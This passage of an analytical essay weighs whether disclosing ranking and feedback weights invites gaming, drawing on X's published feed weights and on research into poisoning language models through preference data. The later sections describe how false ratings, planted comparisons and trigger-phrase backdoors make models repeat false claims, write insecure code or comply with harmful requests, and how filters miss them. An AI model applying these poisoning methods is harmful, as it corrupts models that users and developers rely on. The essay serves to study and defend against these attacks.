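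How well probing works therefore depends on what attackers can see. Arena's rankings are public, and the site reveals the models' names after each vote, so attackers can check whether they identified the models correctly. Someone who presses thumbs-down in ChatGPT sees no effect until a later model appears, and by then the company will have changed many other things. This delay probably protects a chatbot company better than hiding how much weight it gives user feedback would.

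Huang and colleagues tested a defence that works more like a secret key. The site adds random noise to the ratings it publishes and keeps the true ratings private. Attackers who copy the public ranking to look normal also copy its errors, so the site can detect them. The site can explain the method openly because only the noise has to be secret, and it can change the noise at any time. But more noise makes the published ranking less accurate.

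Keeping the filters secret also prevents outsiders from telling whether they work. One person claimed in an online forum to have rigged votes on the live leaderboard. Others in the discussion noted that the site's operators had replied that an attacker might not notice the filtering, but had not said that they blocked this attack. The operators may have been right to reveal so little, but they could let an independent tester, bound to confidentiality, cast some false votes and report how many got past the filters, without publishing the thresholds.

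## X's published ranking weights, 2023 to 2026

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, provides the closest thing to a real test of publishing exact weights on user reactions. It published its weights in 2023, withheld them in January 2026 and published new ones that August. X uses these weights to rank posts in its "For You" feed, not to train a chatbot.

Millions of people write posts on X and want them to reach a large audience, so they may study the published weights and write accordingly. Chatbot users can't tailor answers to published weights in this way, because the company's model writes the answers. The problem on X that is most directly relevant to chatbots is fake reactions to other people's posts, which closely resemble a coordinated rating campaign.

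### From predicted reactions to a ranking

X builds the feed in three stages, which the company explained in 2023 in a text quoted in *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm*. It gathers candidate posts, ranks them with a machine learning model, and applies filters, for example to remove posts from people the user has blocked. The core of the ranking is a sum:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

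Each *p* is the predicted probability that a particular viewer will react to the post in a certain way, such as by liking or reporting it. Each *w* is the weight X gives that reaction. In the current system, a model called Phoenix makes the predictions. Phoenix learned from users' past reactions, so it resembles a reward model, and the list of weights resembles a reward composition.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X released in August 2026, counts about sixty predictions per post. X then adjusts the post's total score. A post from an account the viewer doesn't follow keeps 75% of its score. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%, with a floor of 25%. Someone who knows all the weights still can't calculate where a post will appear, because the probabilities and the competing posts differ from viewer to viewer.

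### The 2023 release

Twitter released its code on March 31, 2023. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that no major social media platform had published its engagement formula before. He also noticed that the weights weren't in the code. Twitter stored them separately because it adjusted them often, so it had to publish them in another file, which it soon updated.

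Of the five levels of disclosure, Twitter published its signals and weights but withheld its data and most of its abuse filters. It withheld the data and the models trained on it because releasing either would have violated users' privacy. For most kinds of rule-breaking, it also withheld the code for training its detection classifiers, because it worried that people would use the code to game the system.

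The table compares X's ranking weights in 2023 and August 2026. The 2023 weights are from Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm*, and the 2026 weights are from Antipov's (2026) Russian article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like").

| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
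| Copying the link to share it | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, combined with mutes and blocks | −43.2 |
| Mute | −74, as above | −58.8 |
| Block | −74, as above | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The largest positive weight in 2023 was 75, for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. Twitter was rewarding posts that started conversations, including arguments. Because the weights were public, ernests could use them in *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* to point out that the ranking would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. 404 Media reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has since confirmed that the algorithm once favoured replies, but said this is "no longer true".

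The published weights had also misled some people. In the first days after the release, Social Media Today shared a list that gave likes a boost of 30, retweets 20 and replies only 1. The list probably came from an earlier, simpler ranking step, and it reversed the order of the main formula, where a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. CSMaP, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, valued a reply at 27 retweets, twice what the table implies. That figure may predate Twitter's update to the file.

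Landian News reported in *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* that it had found no weight for paying subscribers, which it took as a sign that the feed would recommend only them. But Narayanan found the subscribers' advantage elsewhere in the code, which multiplied their posts' scores by two to four. He warned that this multiplier was also easy to misunderstand, because doubling a post's score doesn't necessarily double its audience.

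### Blocking and reporting in concert

Within a week of the release, Twitter's algorithm had an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. The record, CVE-2023-29218, describes how attackers can lower an account's reputation score by getting many others to unfollow, mute, block and report it. NIST, the standards agency that runs the database, lists the weakness as exploited "in the wild in March and April 2023". It rated the attack as simple and requiring no special access.

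Federico Andres Lois, a security researcher, had reported the problem after reading the code. Dark Reading's *Twitter 'Shadow Ban' Bug Gets Official CVE* (2023) quotes his complaint that coordinated accounts could damage someone's reputation "without recourse". Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, asked who was behind the botnets and offered a million-dollar bounty for a conviction. In June, the database marked the record as disputed and added Twitter's formal position that letting these reactions affect the ranking was "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability".

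Twitter had a point, since a feed that ignored blocks and reports would serve its users badly. But its reply didn't address Lois's complaint, which was about coordination.

Attackers could probably have guessed most of what the code revealed, since anyone would expect mass reporting to hurt an account. The code confirmed which actions counted and showed that they could hurt the whole account, not just one post. Lois said he was publishing his findings openly because the weakness was "already popular knowledge".

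The dates support him, though not conclusively. Twitter released the code on March 31, so almost any attack in March must have come before that. But according to Dark Reading, Twitter's source code had leaked before the release, and some attackers may have read it. The record doesn't include victims' names or an estimate of how much reach they lost.

The attack also did not require knowing the weights, because someone trying to bury an account will press every negative button available, whether a report counts for −369 or −100. Knowing the weights would have helped an attacker who had few accounts, with a limit on what each could do, and so had to choose between buttons.

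### Withheld in January, published in August

In January 2026 X published the code of a new ranking system built on the same kind of model as xAI's Grok. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* explains that the code showed that a block counted against a post and a reply in its favour, but not by how much. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X had left out the weights "for security reasons". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the release was "redacted" and gave only a pretence of transparency.

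On May 15, X (2026) added a version of the pipeline that outsiders could run. Musk promised in July to publish the whole codebase, but Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that his earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. On August 13 X published the working weights, along with much of its code for scoring spam and abuse. In an interview reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, X's head of product, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch that this was "the kind of thing that I think people will be fairly shocked" to see released.

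Within seven months, X had published the same kind of information that it had withheld for security. It may have decided that the danger was small, or that good publicity was worth the risk. Shortly before the January release, the European Union had fined X 120 million euros for a lack of transparency, and heise online suggests that X was trying to placate regulators. The release also seems inconsistent with xAI's lawsuit over its training data, because X put the weights in xAI's public code repository, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them.

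According to *What's missing*, a set of anonymous notes on the code, the August release still omitted the instructions given to the AI system that screens posts, Phoenix's trained parameters, and several severity thresholds, which X had replaced with the dummy value 9.99. Spammers could therefore learn what kinds of behaviour X's filters look for, but not how much of it the filters allow.

On the same day, X began testing a tool that shows people whether it has labelled their account or posts in ways that limit their reach. Bell (2026), in *X is testing a tool*, describes it as a way to check for "shadowbanning", or making posts less visible without telling the author. Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, quotes X's aim of letting people judge "whether the system is fair". Such a tool could also help spammers learn which posts get labelled. X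 limits this risk by giving only aggregate figures for the past month, and only to accounts that posted at least ten times then.

### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

Soon after the August release, people were claiming that a single report cancels 468 likes, which is the weight of a report, 234, divided by the weight of a like, 0.5. Malk wrote that "One report can destroy your entire post" in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, a thread posted on the day of the release.

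This is wrong because the formula multiplies the weights by probabilities, not by numbers of likes and reports. Suppose X predicts that a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 1-in-10,000 chance of reporting it:

- the possible like adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025
- the possible report subtracts 0.0001 × 234 = 0.0234

X gives a report a much larger weight than a like, but reports are so much rarer that the two differences almost cancel out. On August 14, X added a comment to its code to explain the weighting. According to Antipov, the comment says that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would hardly affect the score if its weight were small.

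Narayanan's account and the published list of weights show that the 2023 version also used predicted probabilities. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher who simulates social networks, made the easy mistake of telling Engadget that it had counted actual likes and shares.

An actual report affects the ranking indirectly, by changing what Phoenix predicts. According to X's comment, it mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who reported, and it counts only if the post appeared in that person's home feed. If members of a group chat all report a post from a shared link, their reports shouldn't have the same effect as reports from the home feed. X presumably wrote this to reassure people, but organisers of a reporting campaign can also learn from it that their accounts need to see the post in their own home feeds first.

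If a campaign does change the predictions, the large weight helps it. Suppose false reports raise the predicted chance of a report from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 for some viewers. The report term then subtracts 0.234, more than nine times what the like term adds. If no other reaction mattered, the post would fall to the bottom of those viewers' rankings, because X maps all negative totals to a narrow band just above zero.

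The weights alone aren't enough to calculate how many reports it would take to move the prediction that far. That would also require Phoenix's trained parameters and probably user data, and X has published neither. Someone planning a campaign against a chatbot would have the same problem if they knew only its published feedback weight. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* adds that reports may affect moderation and other systems outside the formula, so the published code doesn't prove that mass reporting is harmless.

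### Advice on gaming the feed

Writers quickly turned the August weights into advice. Four days after the release, Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, summarised a Business Insider article that used the new weights to tell users what to post. The summary listed the weights as points per action, the same misreading that produced the figure of 468 likes. Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, wrote for people who promote music and covered native video, "reply loops" and penalties for links.

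People had also given advice on how to rank well when the weights were secret. After the January release, Engadget described a post, viewed more than 350,000 times, that told users X would reward people who "conversate". Others recommended video or sticking to one subject. Thickstun said that nobody could draw those conclusions from what X had released. VentureBeat warned businesses in January that a "tiny fraction" of users could suppress a post by reporting it, but VentureBeat could not have calculated this without the weights. Keeping the weights secret had not reduced the demand for tips, and it made the tips less reliable.

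AI has made it much easier to turn published code into advice. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (ThePeterMick, 2026), an X thread from early December, covers a release with 211 changed files and 15,000 new lines of code. ThePeterMick, who reads every release with the help of Anthropic's Claude, posted a detailed list of dos and don'ts within about a day. A company that publishes its code can no longer count on few people having the patience to read it.

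### X's countermeasures and new weights

On November 19, X added labels to counter posts that push people to reply, share or click, but left them switched off. The early December release checks the labels on the 200 leading candidates for a user's feed. A post with the reply label is supposed to get no credit for predicted replies.

Losing the reply credit could severely reduce a post's score. When the viewer and the author follow each other, a predicted reply to an original post has a weight of 20 instead of the usual 5. A 2% chance of a reply therefore adds 0.4 to the score, while a 5% chance of a like, at the December weight of 0.708, adds only about 0.035. Without the reply credit, such a post would lose more than 90% of the total from these two reactions. However, the last switch that would activate this in the ranking isn't in the public code. ThePeterMick thinks it is probably on,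 but outsiders can't check.

X targeted the reactions with the highest published weights, including replies and shared links. The code also mentions a check for "copy link bait", which would catch authors who ask readers to copy the link. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that authors were responding to the published weights. People were asking for replies and shares long before August, and X hasn't published figures on how common this was before and after.

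X has kept changing the weights. The penalty for a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. The first two increases were exactly 10% and the last was 5%, which looks more like routine tuning than an emergency response to manipulation.

As in the business-plan example, one weight means little without the others. ThePeterMick told readers that "not interested" now carries a larger penalty, but X also raised the weight of a like from 0.5 to 0.708, so the ratio between the two has fallen since August from 86 to 79. The weight of a report stayed at −234, so its ratio to a like fell from 468 to about 331.

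Frequent changes make old weights less useful to a manipulator, but X publishes the new ones too. X would be better protected if it delayed publication, for example by releasing October's weights in December. Users would still learn how much "not interested" had counted, but a manipulator would have only figures two months out of date.

Some of the rules X published may be easier to exploit than the weights because, unlike the weights, they involve actual counts. The August code could lift a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed. By December X had extended this to authors with up to 50,000 followers, and early likes helped determine which new posts were lifted. This early period ends after two hours or 200 views. A few friends who agree to like a post immediately could therefore affect whether it is lifted, but could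 hardly change Phoenix's predictions. Nobody has shown that groups are doing this, but the example suggests that a chatbot company should examine fixed thresholds more closely than weights before it publishes anything.

X may also come to rely more on reactions that people don't give deliberately. In October, Musk said X was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). The August formula already added 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing, so 125 seconds counted as much as a like predicted with certainty. Reading time is harder to solicit than a like, but easy for a bot to fake. Rewarding it also has a drawback for users. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that Twitter didn't seem to reward lingering, because people linger over trashy posts they would never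 recommend.

### When publishing a scoring rule invites gaming

Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in general terms. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022), Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik assume that people know how a decision depends on their score. People differ in their true quality and in how easily they can inflate the score. The more the decision depends on the score, the more they inflate it, and the less it reveals about quality.

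In a simple version, a person's quality *q* and ability to game the score *g* are unrelated, each measured from the average and with a variance of 1. If the decision-maker gives the score a weight of *b*, the person produces a score of *q* + *bg*. The decision is *b* times that score, and its average squared error as an estimate of quality is (1 − *b*)² + *b*⁴.

| How the decision-maker sets the weight | Weight *b* | Error |
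|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the score at face value | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps refitting to the latest data until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Refitting gives too high a weight because it treats the current amount of gaming as fixed, when a lower weight would reduce gaming. Frankel and Kartik therefore recommend committing to a lower weight than the data seem to justify. They don't compare public rules with secret ones. Still, publishing a low weight for user ratings could help a company keep that commitment, because it may be harder to raise the weight quietly later.

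Ganesh Ghalme, Vineet Nair and colleagues (2021) compare public and secret rules in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. In their model, a classifier accepts or rejects people, for instance for loans, and people can spend effort or money to change their applications. When the rule is secret, they try to learn it from other people's results and change their applications to fit their best guess. The "price of opacity" is the classifier's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when the rule is public.

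Secrecy can make the decisions worse. Suppose the public rule gets a share *e* of cases wrong and secrecy changes the outcome in a share *s*. Since there are only two possible outcomes, each change either corrects a mistake or creates one. Corrections can make up at most *e* of all cases, so new mistakes make up at least *s* − *e*, and the error rate rises by at least *s* − 2*e*. If the public rule has a 5% error rate and secrecy changes 14% of outcomes, the error rate rises by at least 4 percentage points.

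On X, for example, an author who believed in 2023 that likes counted thirty times as much as replies would have adapted good posts to the wrong target. But if the public rule fails badly when people game it, *e* is large and the calculation no longer shows that secrecy does harm.

In *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2023), Qiaochu Wang, Yan Huang and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of information a firm might use, for example in hiring. Causal features, such as a relevant skill, make someone better at the job. Correlational features only tend to accompany ability. If the firm publishes its algorithm, both strong and weak applicants may fake the correlational features, which then no longer help the firm tell them apart. Strong applicants have to stand out by improving their skills, which is easier for them than for others, so the firm gets better workers.

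Wang and colleagues find that publication benefits the firm under a broad range of conditions and can make its predictions more accurate. Applicants may be worse off because they have to make the extra effort. The result depends on applicants having something worthwhile to improve. On X, copying a link is closer to a correlational feature. People often copy links to posts they value, but the person posting can also get them to do so by asking. A published weight of 20 could encourage better posts or more of these requests, and X's bait labels are an attempt to prevent the requests.

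These models fit people who post on X better than people who rate chatbot answers, because in all three, people try to improve their own results. Someone who presses thumbs-down on thousands of answers has no skill to improve and isn't applying for anything. If secrecy confuses a saboteur, the company loses nothing, and honest raters don't need to know the weight to say whether they liked an answer. The arguments for transparency in Ghalme's and Wang's papers therefore apply only weakly to thumbs ratings. Frankel and Kartik's argument carries over better, because organisers of a campaign will also try harder when ratings count for more. A chatbot company can reduce that incentive by lowering the weight, whether or not it publishes the number.

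## Experiments that poison a model through its feedback

Poisoning preference data can take far fewer false ratings than a coordinated campaign, because the attacker usually wants to teach the model one narrow thing, such as a false claim or a response to a particular phrase. Most public evidence on how well this works comes from experiments in which researchers poison models they train themselves.

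The attackers in these experiments have different levels of access. Some can only write prompts and rate answers, like any ChatGPT user. Others can write or relabel the training data, and a few also have a copy of the model. A company that explains how it uses ratings doesn't give away its data or model, so an experiment is evidence against disclosure only if the attacker relied on facts the company would publish.

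### An attacker who can only rate

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, assumes the weakest attacker in these experiments, a user who can choose prompts and press thumbs-up or thumbs-down but can't write the model's answers or edit the training data.

This is a serious restriction, because a user can only rate what the model has written. An attacker cannot use ratings to teach a chatbot that an invented animal exists if it always replies that there is no such animal. The attacker therefore needs prompts that sometimes produce the false answer, and then rewards that answer. Hillel and colleagues tested such prompts and found that GPT-5 wrote the false content in 43% of trials. Two open 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, did so in about 47% and 68%.

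The researchers then simulated the feedback logs such a user would leave and trained Zephyr on them with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings without a reward model. In the main runs, 200 of the 2,000 rated examples came from the attacker, and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users. Afterwards, the researchers asked Zephyr about the same subjects without the attacker's prompts.

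| What the attacker promoted | How often the model chose it in multiple choice | How often it appeared in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim about an invented animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the attacker's prompts, up from 5% | No clear effect |
| Fake financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | No clear effect |
| Code with a security flaw | 53% | 60% |

The questions about the animal offered two options, so 51% is about what random choice would give. The change is still large, because the model had previously rejected the claim 95% of the time. The 34% starting point for the fake news is high because small models often guess when asked about financial events.

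The poisoned models' scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a company that checked only general ability would have missed the attack.

Hillel and colleagues also varied the mixture of data in the fake-news experiment. About 100 poisoned examples had a statistically significant effect, and the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time when there were 100 honest examples for each poisoned one. The researchers suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while honest ratings mostly concern other subjects and hardly counteract them. If they are right, the attack should work best on subjects that few other people rate.

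### Where the attack failed

The attack had much less effect on open-ended questions, which are most of what people ask chatbots. With datasets of up to 5,000 examples, the model did not start repeating the invented facts or the fake news, even when the attacker supplied 40% of the examples. With 10,000 examples, 5,000 of them poisoned, the false content appeared in 16% of answers.

The insecure code was an exception. Hillel and colleagues think the model could already write it, so the attack only had to make an existing behavior more common. This makes the coding result the most worrying of the three, since a programmer may not notice the flaw.

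The attack on the invented animal was also far weaker when the researchers replaced KTO with direct preference optimisation. The model chose the false claim in about 11% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 51% under KTO, and repeated it in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues nonetheless call these effects comparable to those under KTO. The result shows that the weakness isn't unique to KTO, but that its severity depends heavily on the training method.

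A commercial chatbot would probably be harder to poison than the model in the experiment. Zephyr learned from ratings alone, whereas OpenAI also rewards correct answers, which should discourage false reports about share prices. The researchers did not train a reward model, so they did not test the best-known way of using ratings in training. Malicious ratings also made up a far larger share of their data than they would at a large service. If a company trained on a million ratings, 100 malicious ones would make up one in 10,000, about a hundredth of the smallest share the researchers tried.

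The experiments also could not test any company's abuse filters. The attack leaves at least a hundred similar ratings on one subject, a pattern a filter might look for.

### What the attacker had to know

A user has to know that ratings affect training to try this attack. OpenAI has confirmed that they do, and users could have guessed it from the rating buttons. The simulated attacker didn't need to know how heavily ratings were weighted in the reward or how feedback was filtered, because the experiment had no competing signals and no filters.

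A real attacker would have more use for details. The weight and the filters would matter for the same reasons as in a rating campaign, and the attacker could tell from the company's training method whether to expect something like 51% or 11%.

Knowing how feedback enters training does not make up for lacking direct access to the training data, however. When Hillel and colleagues placed false examples directly in the training set, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. With the same amount of poisoned data, the ordinary user's attack had no clear effect on open-ended answers, except in code. Someone who had read a complete description of ChatGPT's rewards would still have to get ChatGPT to write the false answers.

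### Attackers who write the training data

Some developers save money by training on public preference datasets, and an outsider may be able to slip entries into them. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who writes both the answers and the preferences but has no control over how the developer uses them. The attacker wants the model to praise or criticise one of six subjects, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees.

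The researchers added 3,500 comparisons to an existing dataset of about 349,000 based on Reddit votes, and 2,000 to a set of about 44,000 from Anthropic. The planted comparisons made up 1% of the first dataset and just under 5% of the second. Reward models trained on the combined data scored the planted kind of answer above the originally preferred one 80% to 95% of the time, on average. Their accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72%, so a routine check would not have revealed the problem.

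The chatbot then wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the chatbot trained on the selected answers. After three rounds, 18 of 24 attacks had succeeded. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as a success if at least 10% of the top-ranked answers mentioned the subject with the intended sentiment and the share was rising. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the 12 attempts at praise, at least 95% of the answers contained it. Users would soon notice a chatbot that brought up Coca Cola in nearly every answer, and the researchers concede that the attack can be too aggressive.

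This attacker needs to know which datasets the developer uses. They could learn this from a list of sources, like the one California's training-data law requires, if it names a public preference dataset. This risk is separate from xAI's concern about rivals. It hardly applies to thumbs ratings, because users can already see the rating buttons.

How well poisoning works also depends on the model. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran the same attacks on 22 models. They altered 3% of a preference dataset so that a model would mention a certain company or political subject whenever the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Such a hidden response to a trigger is called a backdoor. Averaged over four subjects, mentions rose by less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9b and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14b.

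Larger models were not reliably more resistant to poisoning. In the Qwen-2.5 series, the effect grew from 8 points in the smallest model to 78 in the 14-billion-parameter model, then fell to 54 in the largest. In Llama 2, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion. Changing only the trigger phrase raised the result for Tesla in Llama-3-8b from 5 points to 97.

In another set of attacks, Fu and colleagues altered 5% of a different dataset to make the models' answers worse when the trigger appeared. Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, while honesty scores fell by at most 12.

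An attacker could not have predicted such uneven results from a description of the training rewards. They would have had to test the attack on the model, or on a very similar one, before planting the data. People can do this with an open model like Llama, but not with one that a company trains in private.

### What inside knowledge is worth

Researchers can measure the value of inside knowledge by comparing two attackers who change the same number of labels. One picks labels at random. The other has the training data and a model trained on it, and uses both to choose the labels that will do the most damage.

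Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, using direct preference optimisation and a dataset of 42,537 comparisons about harmlessness. Both attackers added a trigger to some prompts and swapped the labels, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. GPT-4 then rated how harmful the model's answers were, from 1 to 5. The table gives the ratings for Llama 2 after five passes through the data.

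| Share of the data changed | Chosen at random | Chosen with inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (about 212 comparisons) | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

The informed attacker did as much harm with 0.5% of the data as the uninformed one did with 4%, so inside knowledge cut the data needed by a factor of eight. The advantage was smaller without a trigger. An informed attacker who changed 25% of the labels then had about the same effect as one who changed 50% at random, and few outsiders could control either share.

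Publishing the reward composition would not have given the attacker this advantage. Publishing the data would have provided only half of what was needed, because the attacker would also have needed the model or a good substitute. Substitutes are unreliable. The comparisons that most influenced Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those that most influenced two other models, Mistral and Gemma. But Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their most influential comparisons, so an attacker who happened to choose a good substitute would keep some of the advantage.

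The factor of eight may also be specific to direct preference optimisation. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that choosing comparisons by a similar score did not make poisoning more efficient in earlier experiments with a reward model and reinforcement learning. They suspect that the extra stage of training gives some protection. Inside knowledge could therefore help an attacker much less against a company that trains a reward model on its users' ratings.

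In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) work out what an attacker with almost complete knowledge could do. The attacker can only flip existing labels in a fixed preference dataset, and aims to make training produce a particular model with as few flips as possible.

The analysis starts from the gradient, which is the push that the data give to the model's settings during training. In the simplified models that Yang and colleagues study, flipping a label always changes this push by the same amount, whatever state the model is in. Let *v*₁ be the change from flipping label 1, and so on, and let each *x* be 1 for a flipped label and 0 for the others. If *g* is the push that the honest data would exert on the attacker's target model, training will settle on that model when the flips cancel the push exactly:

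*x*₁*v*₁ + *x*₂*v*₂ + … + *x*ₙ*v*ₙ = −*g*

The attacker has to find the smallest set of flips that satisfies this equation. If each flip changes the push by at most *L*, the attacker needs at least |*g*|/*L* flips.

Variety in the data makes an attack harder. Suppose every flip changes the push by 1 unit. Nine flips that all act in the same direction can cancel a push of 9, but nine that act at right angles to one another can cancel a push of only 3, the square root of 9. Yang and colleagues use this reasoning to derive conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can reach a given target. A company could check its own data against these conditions, at least for simple models.

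They also used 50 comparisons from the Reddit dataset to test two methods for finding which labels to flip. They had chosen the target so that flipping seven particular labels would reach it, and both methods found all seven. The model retrained on the flipped labels was about 19 times as far from the honestly trained model as from the attacker's target. However, those seven labels were 14% of the data, and the simplified models are much easier to analyse than a chatbot. In more complex models, the effect of a flip generally changes as training proceeds.

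This attacker needs every comparison, the numerical description of every answer, the starting model and the training method's settings. Only a developer that publishes nearly everything, as Ai2 does, would reveal all this. A company that published its list of rewards and their weights would reveal very little of it.

Knowing a reward model's internals also helps the defender. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) found features related to safety inside reward models and used them to score how strongly each comparison taught safety. Flipping the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons made the reward model much worse at judging safety but hardly affected its judgment of ordinary chat. Discarding the lowest-scoring comparisons improved its judgment of safety. A company always has its own reward model and an attacker usually doesn't, so this technique favours the company as long as it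 keeps the reward model private.

### A fixed number or a share of the data

An attacker who knows how large a dataset is may be able to work out how many false entries to plant, but only if success depends on their share of the data. Fu and colleagues measured the effect of the share on how often a model mentioned Tesla. For Llama-3-8b, the results fit the line

log *f* = 143.37*r* − 7.41

where *f* is the share of answers that mention Tesla and *r* is the share of the data that the attacker has altered. According to this line, Tesla appears in 0.06% of answers with no poisoned data, 0.25% with 1%, 4.5% with 3% and about 79% with 5%. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model's behaviour substantially. The line suggests almost the reverse for this model, which hardly reacted to small doses and then changed abruptly.

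Their experiment kept the size of the dataset fixed, so it can't separate the effect of the share of poisoned entries from the effect of their number. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the two independently. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

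Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from examples of good answers. They trained a backdoor into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how well the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

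They did not test preference training, where thumbs ratings usually have their effect, or whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives a realistic version of the later training stages. The fake-news experiment by Hillel and colleagues suggests that in preference training, too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but it included no more than about 10,000 honest examples.

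Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis that points the other way. It found that the number of comparisons attackers must add to a preference dataset grows in proportion to the dataset. Both findings could be right. If honest users never type a trigger phrase, their data doesn't counteract it, however much of that data there is. But someone who wants to change how a chatbot answers common questions has to compete with everyone else who rates those answers.

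For the narrow attacks, then, publishing how many ratings a company uses would tell a poisoner little.

### Defences and their measured effects

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several filters that work on image classifiers, such as looking for examples with unusual internal representations or ones that the model finds hard to learn, but these missed most of the poisoned comparisons. Removing the 10% of comparisons that the model found easiest to learn caught 60% of the poisoned comparisons that the attacker had chosen with inside knowledge. Since the attacker had altered 5% of the data, this also removed about seven unaltered comparisons for every three poisoned ones.

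That filter was much less effective against randomly chosen comparisons. An attacker who learned about it could switch to random choices, but would lose the eightfold advantage of inside knowledge, so a filter can be useful even if attackers know how to avoid it.

Changing the training method helped somewhat. Fu and colleagues compared five methods on Llama 2. The attack's average effect was 30 points under direct preference optimisation and 23 under IPO, the most resistant method, but IPO also made the model behave less normally when the trigger was absent. Another method, designed for unreliable labels, reduced the effect by little more than a point. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoning also had less effect when training kept the model closer to the original or made fewer passes through the data.

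Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend training the reward model and the chatbot on data from different sources. In their experiments, an attacker who poisoned only the reward model would probably succeed only if the chatbot already mentioned the target subject in more than 5.3% of its answers. An attacker who poisoned only the chatbot's training examples would need a reward model that preferred the planted answers at least 83% of the time. A clean reward model choosing among a poisoned chatbot's answers picked few of the planted ones in the early rounds, but began to pick them once most of the answers mentioned the subject, so this defence has to start early.

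Further training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, the trigger gradually became less reliable over at least 1,700 more training steps, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

A company could announce most of these measures without making them less effective. Someone who knows that the reward model and the chatbot learn from separate sources still has to tamper with both sources. The details of filters are more sensitive, as they are on Arena.

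### What publishing an attack achieves

Supporters of openness argue that outsiders can find such flaws only if they know how a system works. In the MIT study, for example, Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's first statement on the sycophantic GPT-4o when explaining that companies update their models using feedback from ordinary users. The company's disclosure had helped them recognise and study a risk, and they contacted major chatbot providers about their findings. An attacker could have read the same statement, but would have had less reason to report the flaw.

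All the studies also depended on open models or public preference data, because the researchers could not study what companies kept secret. Hillel and colleagues write that they could not evaluate safeguards that commercial systems may have, so nobody outside those companies can tell whether the attack would work on a commercial chatbot. As with Arena's vote filters, a company could settle this by testing the attack and publishing only the success rate.

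Researchers who publish attacks face a similar dilemma about disclosure and have resolved it differently. Pathmanathan and colleagues released their code. Fu and colleagues also released code but said they left out details that might lead to new attacks. Souly and colleagues released neither code nor data, and argued that defenders should not be caught unaware by attacks "they thought were impossible".

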